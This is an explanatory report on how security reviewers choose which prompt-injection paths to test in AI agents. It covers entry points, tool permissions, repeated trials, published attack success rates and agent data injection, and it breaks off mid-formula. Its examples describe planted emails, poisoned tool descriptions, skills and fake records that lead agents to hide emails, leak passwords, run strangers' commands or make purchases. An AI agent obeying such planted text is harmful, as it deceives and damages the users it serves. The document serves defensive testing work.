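# How security reviewers choose where to test AI agents: reachable inputs, tools and logged failures

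## What does a security reviewer of an AI agent have to choose between?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results to complete a task. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, and the same agents read emails and web pages that strangers wrote. A security reviewer tests whether a stranger can steer the agent into doing harm. There are far more ways to try this than any budget allows reviewers to test, so they have to decide which to test first.

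### How an agent works, and how an attacker gets in

This report uses the definition of an agent from Willison (2025), *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool request, the surrounding program (the harness) runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute it and update the state. The loop ends when the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused to continue.

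The model gets its knowledge of the tools from text. The Model Context Protocol (2024), or MCP, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It defines a tool by a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool expects. In the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's software requests the list of tools from the server that offers them and may place it in the model's context. Whoever writes a tool description is therefore writing text that the model may read.

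Reviewers follow what an agent did in a run by reading its trace, the ordered record of its tool calls, arguments and results. The model picks the tools and fills in the arguments at run time, so similar requests can lead to different sequences of calls (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026, *ChainFuzzer*).

The attack that most concerns reviewers is prompt injection, in which text planted in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads rather than from its user. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all arrive as text in the same context, and the model has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, wrote in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*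 that this is a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an email assistant. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

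### A support agent with 336 paths

A customer-support agent at an online shop, for example, has four entry points (places where text or data enters its context): customer emails, public web pages, the company's internal wiki, and the descriptions that outside suppliers write for their tools. Its four tools let it search customer records, send email, issue refunds and save memory notes that it will read in later conversations.

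A path is a route from an entry point, through the model and possibly several tools, to a sensitive operation, meaning one that can cause harm if an attacker influences it. An email that leads the agent to issue a refund is a path with one tool call. A web page that leads the agent to search the customer records and then email the result to a stranger is a path with two. For a first count, assume that any of the four tools can end a path and that tools can repeat. With *E* entry points and *T* tools, there are *E* × *T*^*k* paths with exactly *k* tool calls.

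A tester will want to try more than one attack text on each path, and to run each text more than once. The table assumes 10 texts and 20 runs of each, or 200 runs per path. Its last column keeps the four entry points but raises the number of tools to 50, close to the average Wu and colleagues found in 20 popular open-source agent applications (998 tools in all).

| Tool calls in the path | Paths with 4 tools | Runs needed with 4 tools | Paths with 50 tools |
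|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 | 12,800 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 256 | 51,200 | 500,000 |
| Total | 336 | 67,200 | 510,200 |

If each run takes one minute, testing the 16 shortest paths takes a little over two days, and testing all 336 takes nearly seven weeks. Running tests in parallel takes less time but costs the same. Developers also keep changing models, prompts and policies, so the testing is never finished. Dehghantanha therefore recommends building security tests into the release process.

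The count is rough. Many of the 336 make no sense as attacks, such as three memory notes in a row, and a reviewer would strike them out in minutes. But the count also omits attacks that use more than three calls or spread their text over two entry points. A more careful count would change the total, but it would still be too large to test in full, at least for an agent with 50 tools.

Using one good attack text instead of ten saves runs, but it can lead a reviewer to badly underestimate an agent's vulnerability, as an experiment that CAISI ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests. The testers attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that Anthropic has long since replaced. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The two teams then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they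 had held back for testing. Even ten variants are a small sample of what CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls an "enormous space of possible natural language attacks".

### Why the same test needs repeating

Repeating an identical test twenty times is necessary with agents, though it would be a waste in most software testing. A model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce a different tool call the second time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) adds that early differences compound, so one different choice of tool near the start can change the rest of the run.

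The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attack works one time in twenty, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and twenty runs have about a 64% chance of catching it at least once. Even if the attack fails in all twenty runs, this is limited evidence of safety, because its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

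Low rates like these do occur. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, twenty runs would produce at least one success only about one time in ten, and even the full 200 runs on a path would produce none more than a third of the time. These estimates are rough because the competition's rates average over attempts of very uneven quality rather than repeats of one attack.

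An attacker who can retry without penalty gains in the same way. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, again on the 2024 model, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 independent attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%. It reached only 80% because the tasks differed a great deal, as CAISI's breakdown by task confirms. Repeated attempts can therefore expose attacks that work sometimes, but they do little to expose attacks that almost never work.

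*DUMA-Bench* also uses a stricter measure, which estimates the probability that all of *k* independent trials go well. If *c* out of *n* trials went well, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

On this measure, an agent that stayed secure in 18 of 20 runs (90%) has only about a 55% chance of staying secure five times in a row.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), however, ran 60 of its test cases three times each and found that the overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable. In 16 of 30 categories, the number of successful attacks was the same every time. One run over many cases may therefore be enough to compare whole agents. It is less reliable for choosing between individual paths, because the count changed in the other 14 categories, and even where it didn't, the attacks may have succeeded on different cases each time.

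### Possible paths, paths that run, and confirmed vulnerabilities

The support agent's 336 paths are only possible paths, meaning that the entry point and tools in each one exist and nothing obvious stops data from travelling from the entry point to the tools. A path runs when the agent takes in content from the entry point and then makes that sequence of calls, which a reviewer can check in a trace. A vulnerability is confirmed when a tester has planted text at the entry point and observed that it changed the sensitive operation in a way that does harm.

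A diagram that connects an input to a tool is not enough to establish a vulnerability. The shop's agent follows the path from customer email to refund every day, as it should, because its job is to handle refund requests. That path becomes a vulnerability if the wording of an email can obtain a refund that the shop's rules forbid, which the diagram doesn't show. The path from a public web page to a refund may never run, if the agent only consults web pages about delivery times. In that case, a reviewer who reported it as a vulnerability because the diagram connects the two would be wrong.

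In 20 applications, Wu and colleagues extracted 2,388 candidate chains of tools that end in a sensitive operation. They found prompts that made the agent follow 2,213 of those chains in five runs out of five. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, or about one for every six or seven candidates, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. Far fewer candidates were lost in getting the chains to run than in confirming vulnerabilities. However, the testers kept rewriting each prompt until the agent followed the chain, so a chain that ran in their tests might never run in ordinary use.

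Reviewers can also be too quick to dismiss a path. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other tools for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

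### What reviewers go by, and what each can see

Reviewers use three kinds of evidence to choose among possible paths. They find out which entry points are reachable, meaning an attacker can write to them. Anyone can email the shop, for example, but few outsiders can edit its wiki. They check what the agent's tools are allowed to do and which guards limit them, such as an allowlist, a sandbox or a human who approves each refund. They also search the logs for failures, where the agent made a mistake, exceeded its task, was stopped by a guard, or prompted a user complaint or a monitor alert.

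A reviewer's access to this evidence depends on who the reviewer is. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) list the usual arrangements. A company's internal teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have either of the two. Outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define these terms for incident investigators in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, but their definitions also suit reviewers. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access instead covers the deployment's logs, prompts, tool-call traces and configuration. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe. They add that real access is often patchier than this, and an investigator may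 have logs but no system prompt, for instance.

Other papers define the levels of access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. That kind of access is little help in choosing which paths to test, because a reviewer would learn whether the support agent's refund tool has a spending limit from the agent's configuration, not from its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, documentation and logs into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and reports that outsiders currently get very little of it. Third parties often have only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to grant it.

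A developer's own red team, the staff who attack a product to find its weaknesses, is best placed because it can read the tool code, change the configuration and test before release. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's internal automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection in its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, and that the company shipped an update in response.

Government institutes have an intermediate level of access, on terms they negotiate. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI says helped the CAISI team understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released product. UK AISI received more access in a separate project on safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes and the option of having some protections switched off so that it could test parts of the system separately. Developers can change these terms. In 2026 OpenAI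 announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

Outside testers may have to work from the running product and whatever the developer publishes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, names a visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. A tester could make a first list of tools from this, but not of every permission behind them. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had somewhat more information. They could read the conversation so far, knew the exact action they had to provoke, and saw which tools the agent had already used, but not the full tool definitions. The organisers concede that a real attacker would usually know less. A black-box reviewer of the support agent would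 have to use some of those 3,200 runs just to find out that it can issue refunds.

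## Which inputs can an attacker reach, and does it matter which one is used?

A reviewer finds out which inputs an attacker can reach by listing the agent's entry points and noting who can write to each one, how hard that would be for an attacker, and how long the text stays where the agent can read it. Entry points that no plausible attacker can write to need few tests, so this list reduces the number of tests needed. The list doesn't show which of the remaining entry points is the most dangerous, because the same planted text can fail at one and succeed at another, even against the same model.

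### Who can write where

Dehghantanha's survey sorts attackers by their access. An outsider without privileges sends the agent messages as any user would. A malicious content provider controls something the agent may read, such as a web page or a PDF, and need not be a user. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component that developers install, such as a plugin. An insider can edit prompts, settings or internal documents. An attacker may also take over an outside service that the agent relies on, such as an email account, and send text through a channel that looks legitimate.

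The survey lists eight attack surfaces: prompts and outside content, document indexing, document retrieval, tools, cloud services, memory, communication between agents, and the supply chain. For each, it gives the conditions an attack needs and where its effects persist. An attacker needs little more than the ability to send a message or host a web page to plant text there, and the effect usually lasts for one session. Indexing builds a searchable store of documents, from which the agent's software later retrieves the best matches and adds them to the model's context. To poison that store, an attacker must change the documents that go into it, but the planted text then stays in the index. Poisoned memory also outlasts the session, and a compromised component can return with every update. The survey includes tools and cloud services mainly because loose permissions let an attacker do more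 once inside, but their results also carry text back to the model.

The table applies these questions to the support agent. Its entries are guesses about an invented shop. A reviewer of a real shop would check them, for example by trying to edit the wiki from a customer's account.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails (user messages) | Anyone | Almost nothing | One conversation |
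| Customer records (tool results) | Customers, in fields such as name and delivery notes | An account, perhaps a small order | Until someone edits the record |
| Public web pages (retrieved documents) | The page's owner and anyone who can comment on it | A free comment, or a page that ranks well in searches | Until someone changes the page |
| Internal wiki (retrieved documents) | Staff, or an intruder with a staff login | A stolen or misused login | Until a colleague notices |
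| Suppliers' tool descriptions | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | A tool the shop wants, or a break-in at the supplier | Every conversation while the tool is connected |
| Memory notes | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read | One email, if the agent saves what it says | Later conversations, until someone deletes the note |
| Messages from other agents (none connected yet) | Those agents, and anyone who can steer or impersonate them | Depends on how the agents identify each other | As long as any agent keeps passing it on |
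| Installed skills (none yet) | The skill's author | A skill the shop wants | Every conversation that loads the skill |

The earlier count of four entry points left out customer records and memory notes. Customers type part of the records, even though the records look like internal data. Including both sources brings the count to six and raises the number of possible paths with up to three tool calls from 336 to 504.

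If an email can persuade the agent to save a note, anyone who can email the agent can write to its memory. This route is easy to overlook because no outsider can write to memory directly. A reviewer therefore has to trace text from each reachable entry point to wherever the agent might store it. Dehghantanha points out that planted content can take effect hours or days later. A test that wipes the agent's state after every conversation would miss a poisoned note, so the tester has to plant the text in one conversation and look for the effect in another.

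### Text that arrives with a tool

An attacker who writes a tool description can reach the model without waiting for the agent to open an email or a web page. According to *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), the agent's software sends the model a list of all configured tools along with the user's query. One supplier's description can therefore reach the model in conversations that never use that supplier's tool. According to *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep working across many queries, a malicious description can push the model towards choosing or misusing a tool before any tool has returned a result.

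Skills raise a similar problem. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that a developer installs so that the agent can do a particular kind of task. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma Security's argument that skills are harder to monitor than tools. Defenders can log the inputs and outputs of an MCP tool call, but a skill's text goes straight into the model's context, where its effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

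Checking a skill before installing it offers limited protection. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mail skill whose code sends an email with whatever body the model has written. The harmless version's written instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the malicious version's tell it to copy a password from its context into the email. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who checked only the code would pass both.

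Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a check gives the same verdict to a safe skill and to one that an attacker can cause to leak, no sound policy based on that check can exempt either skill from supervision while it runs. The proof doesn't apply to a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the line about the password. But a malicious author can word the instructions so that the reviewer misses their meaning and the agent later follows them. A vetted skill therefore still belongs in the inventory as an entry point its author can write to.

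How often suppliers plant such text is uncertain, and most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against it. One of them, Ox Security, analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious text in a tool's description or other metadata), and 16% ran code as soon as they were installed or imported. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or import, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

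These are shares of the flagged components only. If Ox had flagged one MCP server in a hundred, for instance, 22% of the flagged ones would be about one in 450 of all servers. Island, which sells a browser for companies, used a broader base and found at least one sign of embedded instructions or manipulated output in about 3.3% of server builds. Such a sign doesn't establish that there was an attack. northecho-dev published a small scan of 1,139 MCP servers in which the rules for injected text flagged seven, and a manual check found no tool poisoning in any of them. Two were security tools that contained a typical attack phrase because they search for it. The scan could have missed descriptions that its rules didn't recognise, so it isn't good evidence that poisoning is absent, but it does show that a raw count of flags is poor evidence of poisoning.

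For the shop, a poisoned description is probably less likely than a malicious email, but it would reach far more conversations. With only a few suppliers, a reviewer can read every description in an hour, which is much less work than testing them all. The reviewer should also keep copies for comparison, because a supplier can change the text later. Ox reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't verify the code. But comparing versions would not have exposed most of the malicious servers, because 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

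### The same text in two places

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of an attack matters when its text stays the same. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks in simulated settings while planted text tries to make it do something else. Its four task suites cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The researchers gave the agent a tool under the attacker's control, then added the attack text to the tool's result in one condition and the same text to the tool's description in the other. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criteria for success fixed. They tested 13 models from six providers in all four suites, for a total of 6,830 attempts.

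The location of the planted text makes a large difference for some models, but in opposite directions, so it seems to matter little on average. Overall, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time when the text was in a tool result and 31.5% when it was in a tool description. Gemini-3-Flash followed the text in 8.8% of attempts when it was in a result and 74.6% when it was in a description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4 never carried out the attack in any suite when the text was in a result, but did so 29.4% of the time when it was in a description.

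Testing only tool results would suggest that Gemini-3-Flash is much safer than GPT-4.1, while testing only descriptions would suggest the reverse. The order changes in this way for 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%). The share ranges from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office suite. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point barely predicted its rank on the other.

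Sakib and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the individual attempts. Location alone explained almost none of the variation. The combination of model and location explained a good deal, and the combination of model and attacker's goal explained even more. A reviewer who varies the entry point but always asks the agent for the same malicious action would therefore miss a larger source of variation than the one they are testing.

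#### How much risk does a single test miss?

To measure what a test of tool results alone leaves out, the researchers define worst-surface risk as the higher of the two attack success rates (ASR) for model *m* in suite *s*:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(m,s)=\max\big(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{result}}(m,s),\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{description}}(m,s)\big).$$

A model's underestimate is its worst-surface risk minus the attack success rate in tool results, averaged over the suites. The mean underestimate across the 13 models is 9.1 percentage points, but the median is 1.4. GPT-4o is close to the median. It was more vulnerable to attacks in descriptions than in tool results only in the travel suite, by 5.7 points, which averages out to 1.4 over four suites.

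The mean is so much higher because of two models. The underestimate is 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4, which together make up about four-fifths of the total. Without them, the mean falls to 2.1 points. For most of the models, testing only tool results would have estimated the risk roughly correctly. But the two exceptions looked the safest in tool results, where they were the only models with an attack success rate below 10%. Both were well above 10% in descriptions.

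#### Can earlier tests predict the weaker entry point?

A reviewer who has tested a model in other applications may want to know whether its weak point carries over to a new one. To check this, Sakib and colleagues used three of four suites to find out whether results or descriptions were riskier for each of 13 models, then attacked that entry point in the remaining suite. They set aside each suite in turn, which gave 52 predictions, of which 40 (76.9%) were correct.

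Attacks at the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the testers always used tool results. Always attacking the weaker entry point would have succeeded 46.5% of the time, so the prediction achieved about 72% of the possible improvement. It helped in all four suites. With only 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point gain runs from −1.5 to 18.2 points, so the true gain could be zero.

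The same two models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, also account for this gain. Descriptions were their weaker point in every suite, so the method always chose correctly for them. Their gains alone raise the average over all 13 models by 7.3 points, more than the whole improvement of 6.6. For the other eleven models, the method must have done a little under one point worse on average than simply testing tool results. The experiment gives good evidence that a very strong weakness carries over from one kind of task to another, but little reason to rely on a weak preference. Several models, including Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small, had different weak points in different suites. An earlier analysis also did not find that preferences carried over to models from a provider it had left out.

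#### Defences that cover one entry point

In the banking suite, the researchers tested three defences on three of the models. The first repeats the user's request to the model. The second, spotlighting, puts markers around outside content so the model can tell it apart from instructions. The third, a tool filter, withholds the specifications of some tools from the model.

| Defence | Attack success in tool results | Attack success in descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
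|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request reduced attacks through tool results by 7.7 points but didn't reduce attacks through descriptions, which rose slightly, possibly by chance. Sakib and colleagues write in their introduction that both prompt-based defences substantially reduce attacks through tool results, but spotlighting reduced them by only 0.7 points in this test. The filter stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from completing more than half of the ordinary tasks it had been completing. Three models and one suite are too few to rank defences in general, but the results are enough to show that a reviewer who has tested a defence against malicious emails shouldn't assume it also works against a malicious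 supplier.

The main experiment is also limited to two entry points and essentially one style of attack text, which the testers did not adapt to either place. A real attacker would adapt it, so both rates could be higher. Some comparisons rest on few attempts, such as GPT-4.1's rates of 96% and 4% in the Slack suite, which come from 25 attempts each. The two conditions may also differ in how often the text reaches the model, because a tool description is in its context from the start, while a tool result appears only after the agent calls the tool. That could explain part of Gemini-3-Flash's weakness to attacks in descriptions, but not GPT-4.1's opposite pattern.

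### Success rates that developers and competitions publish

Developers now report attack success separately for different settings, such as coding and web browsing, often in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. The tasks and tools change between settings along with the entry point, so these figures give a rough guide to where an agent is weak but can't isolate the effect of the entry point the way Sakib and colleagues' experiment does.

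In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers planted text where an outsider might plausibly write, such as a review or message field, an advertisement on a web page, or a comment in a code repository. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call ordinary tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%), and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% and 0.6%).

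The most successful strategies also differed between settings. Only one strategy appeared in the organisers' top three by success rate for more than one setting. A reviewer who develops an attack against the support agent's email and then reuses it on web pages may therefore find a low success rate because the attack is a poor fit, and so overestimate how safe the web pages are. The organisers suggest that the coding figure may be low because their coding scenarios used real transcripts, which resemble the data developers use in safety training.

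Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, has kept running it with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate bug bounty for attacks on deployed agent products. The bounty should be closer to the conditions a reviewer cares about.

Attack success rates can differ between settings by much more than they did in the competition. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reviewer who had seen only the coding result could easily have concluded that the model was immune.

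Before comparing rates, a reviewer also has to check how many attempts the attacker had. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, averaged over attempts of all kinds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. In Anthropic's own browser tests, an attacker that adapted its text over 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and in 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates measure different things, so the gap between 0.5% and 8.0% doesn't show that browsing is 16 times as risky as other uses.

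A list of weak entry points found in an older model may be badly out of date for a newer one. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in the company's agent safety tests, the model improved most over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, though at the 95% confidence level attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. It also comes from the developer's own tests, so an organization that runs the model with different tools would need to repeat them.

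### False facts instead of orders

Planted text can also do harm without giving the agent an instruction. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that follows the user's plan exactly, but fills in the bank account for a transfer with a value the attacker supplied. Many defences can miss this because they look for text that reads like an order.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study a form of this in which the attacker falsifies facts that the agent has good reason to rely on. An agent receives an email as a record with several fields. It can normally rely on the sender's address, which the mail system fills in, but the sender can put anything in the subject and body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that imitates the layout of the surrounding records. An ordinary program would still treat all of it as the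 body of one email, but a language model may read part of it as a second email from someone else, such as the user's colleague.

The researchers describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection with a short formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *D*<sub>T</sub> the trusted data, *D*<sub>U</sub> the untrusted data and *D*<sub>A</sub> the attacker's text, and let ‖ mean that one text has been inserted into another. When an injected instruction works, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text had been among its instructions:

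$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I\Vert D_A,(D_T,\,D_U)).$$

When agent data injection works, the model behaves almost as if the text had been among the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,\,D_U)).$$

The attacker writes to the same entry point in both cases, but in the second the agent keeps working on the user's task with false information.

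Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on real products. A product review made web agents, including Claude in Chrome, press a "Buy Now" button when they were trying to open more reviews. A comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, appeared to come from a project's maintainer and led coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to run a stranger's command. In another attack, a proposed code change came with a false record of a review, and the agents accepted the change without reading the code. Most of these agents asked the user for approval first, but this gave little protection because the request in Claude in Chrome didn't show which element the agent was about to click, and the coding agents justified their actions with the false facts.

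In tests of six models from late 2025 with no defence in place, the false data misled them in 31% to 43% of cases when it was in structured records and in 33% to 100% when it was on web pages. The researchers then added 108 attacks of the new kind to AgentDojo and tested an agent built on GPT-5.2. The new attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks. A filter meant to detect prompt injection caught 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the 108 new ones.

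The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. The 935 instruction attacks came from an established benchmark, and developers have had time to train models against similar ones. The 108 data attacks were new and made for the experiment. New instruction attacks might have succeeded much more than 0.2% of the time, just as new attacks far outperformed existing ones in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is safer to conclude that a good score against known instruction attacks is little evidence of resistance to false data.

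Some measures did help. The click attack failed against OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas labels page elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict. In the GPT-5.2 tests, adding random codes to field names reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. Strictly tracking the source of each piece of data stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

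An attacker also needs to know how the agent formats its data. The format is easy to find for open-source tools and harder for cloud services, although Choi told The Hacker News that his team had extracted it from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but nobody had told the team of a fix. The outlet found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

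The reviewer therefore needs a more detailed inventory than a note that strangers can email the support agent. The reviewer has to list the fields in each email and each record, mark the ones an outsider can fill in, and find out which fields the agent relies on to make decisions. If the agent checks the sender's address before it issues a refund, a customer email needs at least two tests. In one, the body asks for a refund that the rules forbid. In another, the body is made to look like a message from a different sender.

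## Which tools and permissions make a reachable input dangerous?

An email from a stranger can do little harm through an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, but it can do much more if the agent can pay refunds or read other customers' records. After listing the reachable entry points, a reviewer therefore ranks the tools by the damage an attacker could do with each, then looks for combinations that are more dangerous than any single tool. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, links the growth of an agent's attack surface to broader tool access and a widening range of outside data sources.

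### Ranking tools one at a time

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sort tools into three risk levels. A low-risk tool only reads data, or its effects stay within the agent's own working state. A medium-risk tool makes changes to the user's data that are limited in reach or that the user can reverse. A high-risk tool does something that nobody can undo, that outsiders can see, or that transfers value, such as deleting a file, sending an email or moving money.

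Two people applied these criteria to the tools in the paper's benchmark and sometimes disagreed, for example over whether creating an email draft is low or medium risk. They settled each disagreement by choosing the higher level, because a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool. That is sensible for a defence, but a reviewer with a limited number of tests has to use high ratings more sparingly, because a list on which nearly everything is high risk doesn't help them choose what to test.

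The table applies the three levels to the support agent, again with assumed permissions.

| Tool | What the shop allows | What the task needs | Can the shop undo it? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | Every customer's record | The record of the customer who wrote | Nothing to undo until the data leaves the shop | Low |
| Save memory notes | Any text, which the agent reads in all later conversations | Short facts, which it reads only when the same customer writes again | Yes, once someone notices the note | Medium |
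| Send email | Any text to any address | Replies to the customer who wrote | No | High |
| Issue refunds | Any order and any amount | Eligible orders, up to the price paid | Only by recovering the money | High |

The gap between the second and third columns is permission that the agent holds but doesn't need. The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, says that a component should have only the authority its current task requires. Removing unneeded permission often takes less work than testing whether it can be misused. If the payment system refuses any refund above the price paid, the reviewer needs a few tests to confirm that the limit works, instead of hundreds to find out whether some email can cause the agent to issue a larger one.

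A tool's reach also depends on whose credentials it uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, studied agents that answer questions by querying databases. Many of these agents connect through one shared account, which can read far more data than most users are allowed to see. The database can't identify the user behind each query, so its rules for individual users have no effect. In the paper's example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table, and the agent returns personal records that the user's own account could not have opened.

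Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It works as designed, but someone who lacks the authority for an action tricks it into using its own. If the support agent searches records with a shop-wide login, only the model's judgement prevents one customer from getting another's address. A reviewer should give that search tool a higher testing priority than one that uses the login of the customer who wrote in, even if the two tools have the same name and description.

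### Counting the tools an attacker could use

Iyer and Babu also turn their risk levels into three measures of exposure. Let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the set of tools the model can see at step *t*, and let *ρ*<sub>i</sub> be the risk level of tool *i*. The basic measure is the number of visible tools with medium or high risk:

$$\mathrm{AS}(V_t)=\big|\{\,i\in V_t:\rho_i\in\{\text{medium},\text{high}\}\,\}\big|.$$

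Each of these tools also has a set of authorisation facts, *α*<sub>i</sub>, such as "the recipient is confirmed", that should be true before the agent uses it. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the set of facts established so far, the number of unauthorised tools that the model can nevertheless see is

$$\mathrm{UE}(V_t)=\big|\{\,i\in V_t:\rho_i\neq\text{low and }\alpha_i\nsubseteq s_t\,\}\big|.$$

The weighted version adds up a penalty for every visible tool, so that a transfer of money counts for more than a change to a calendar:

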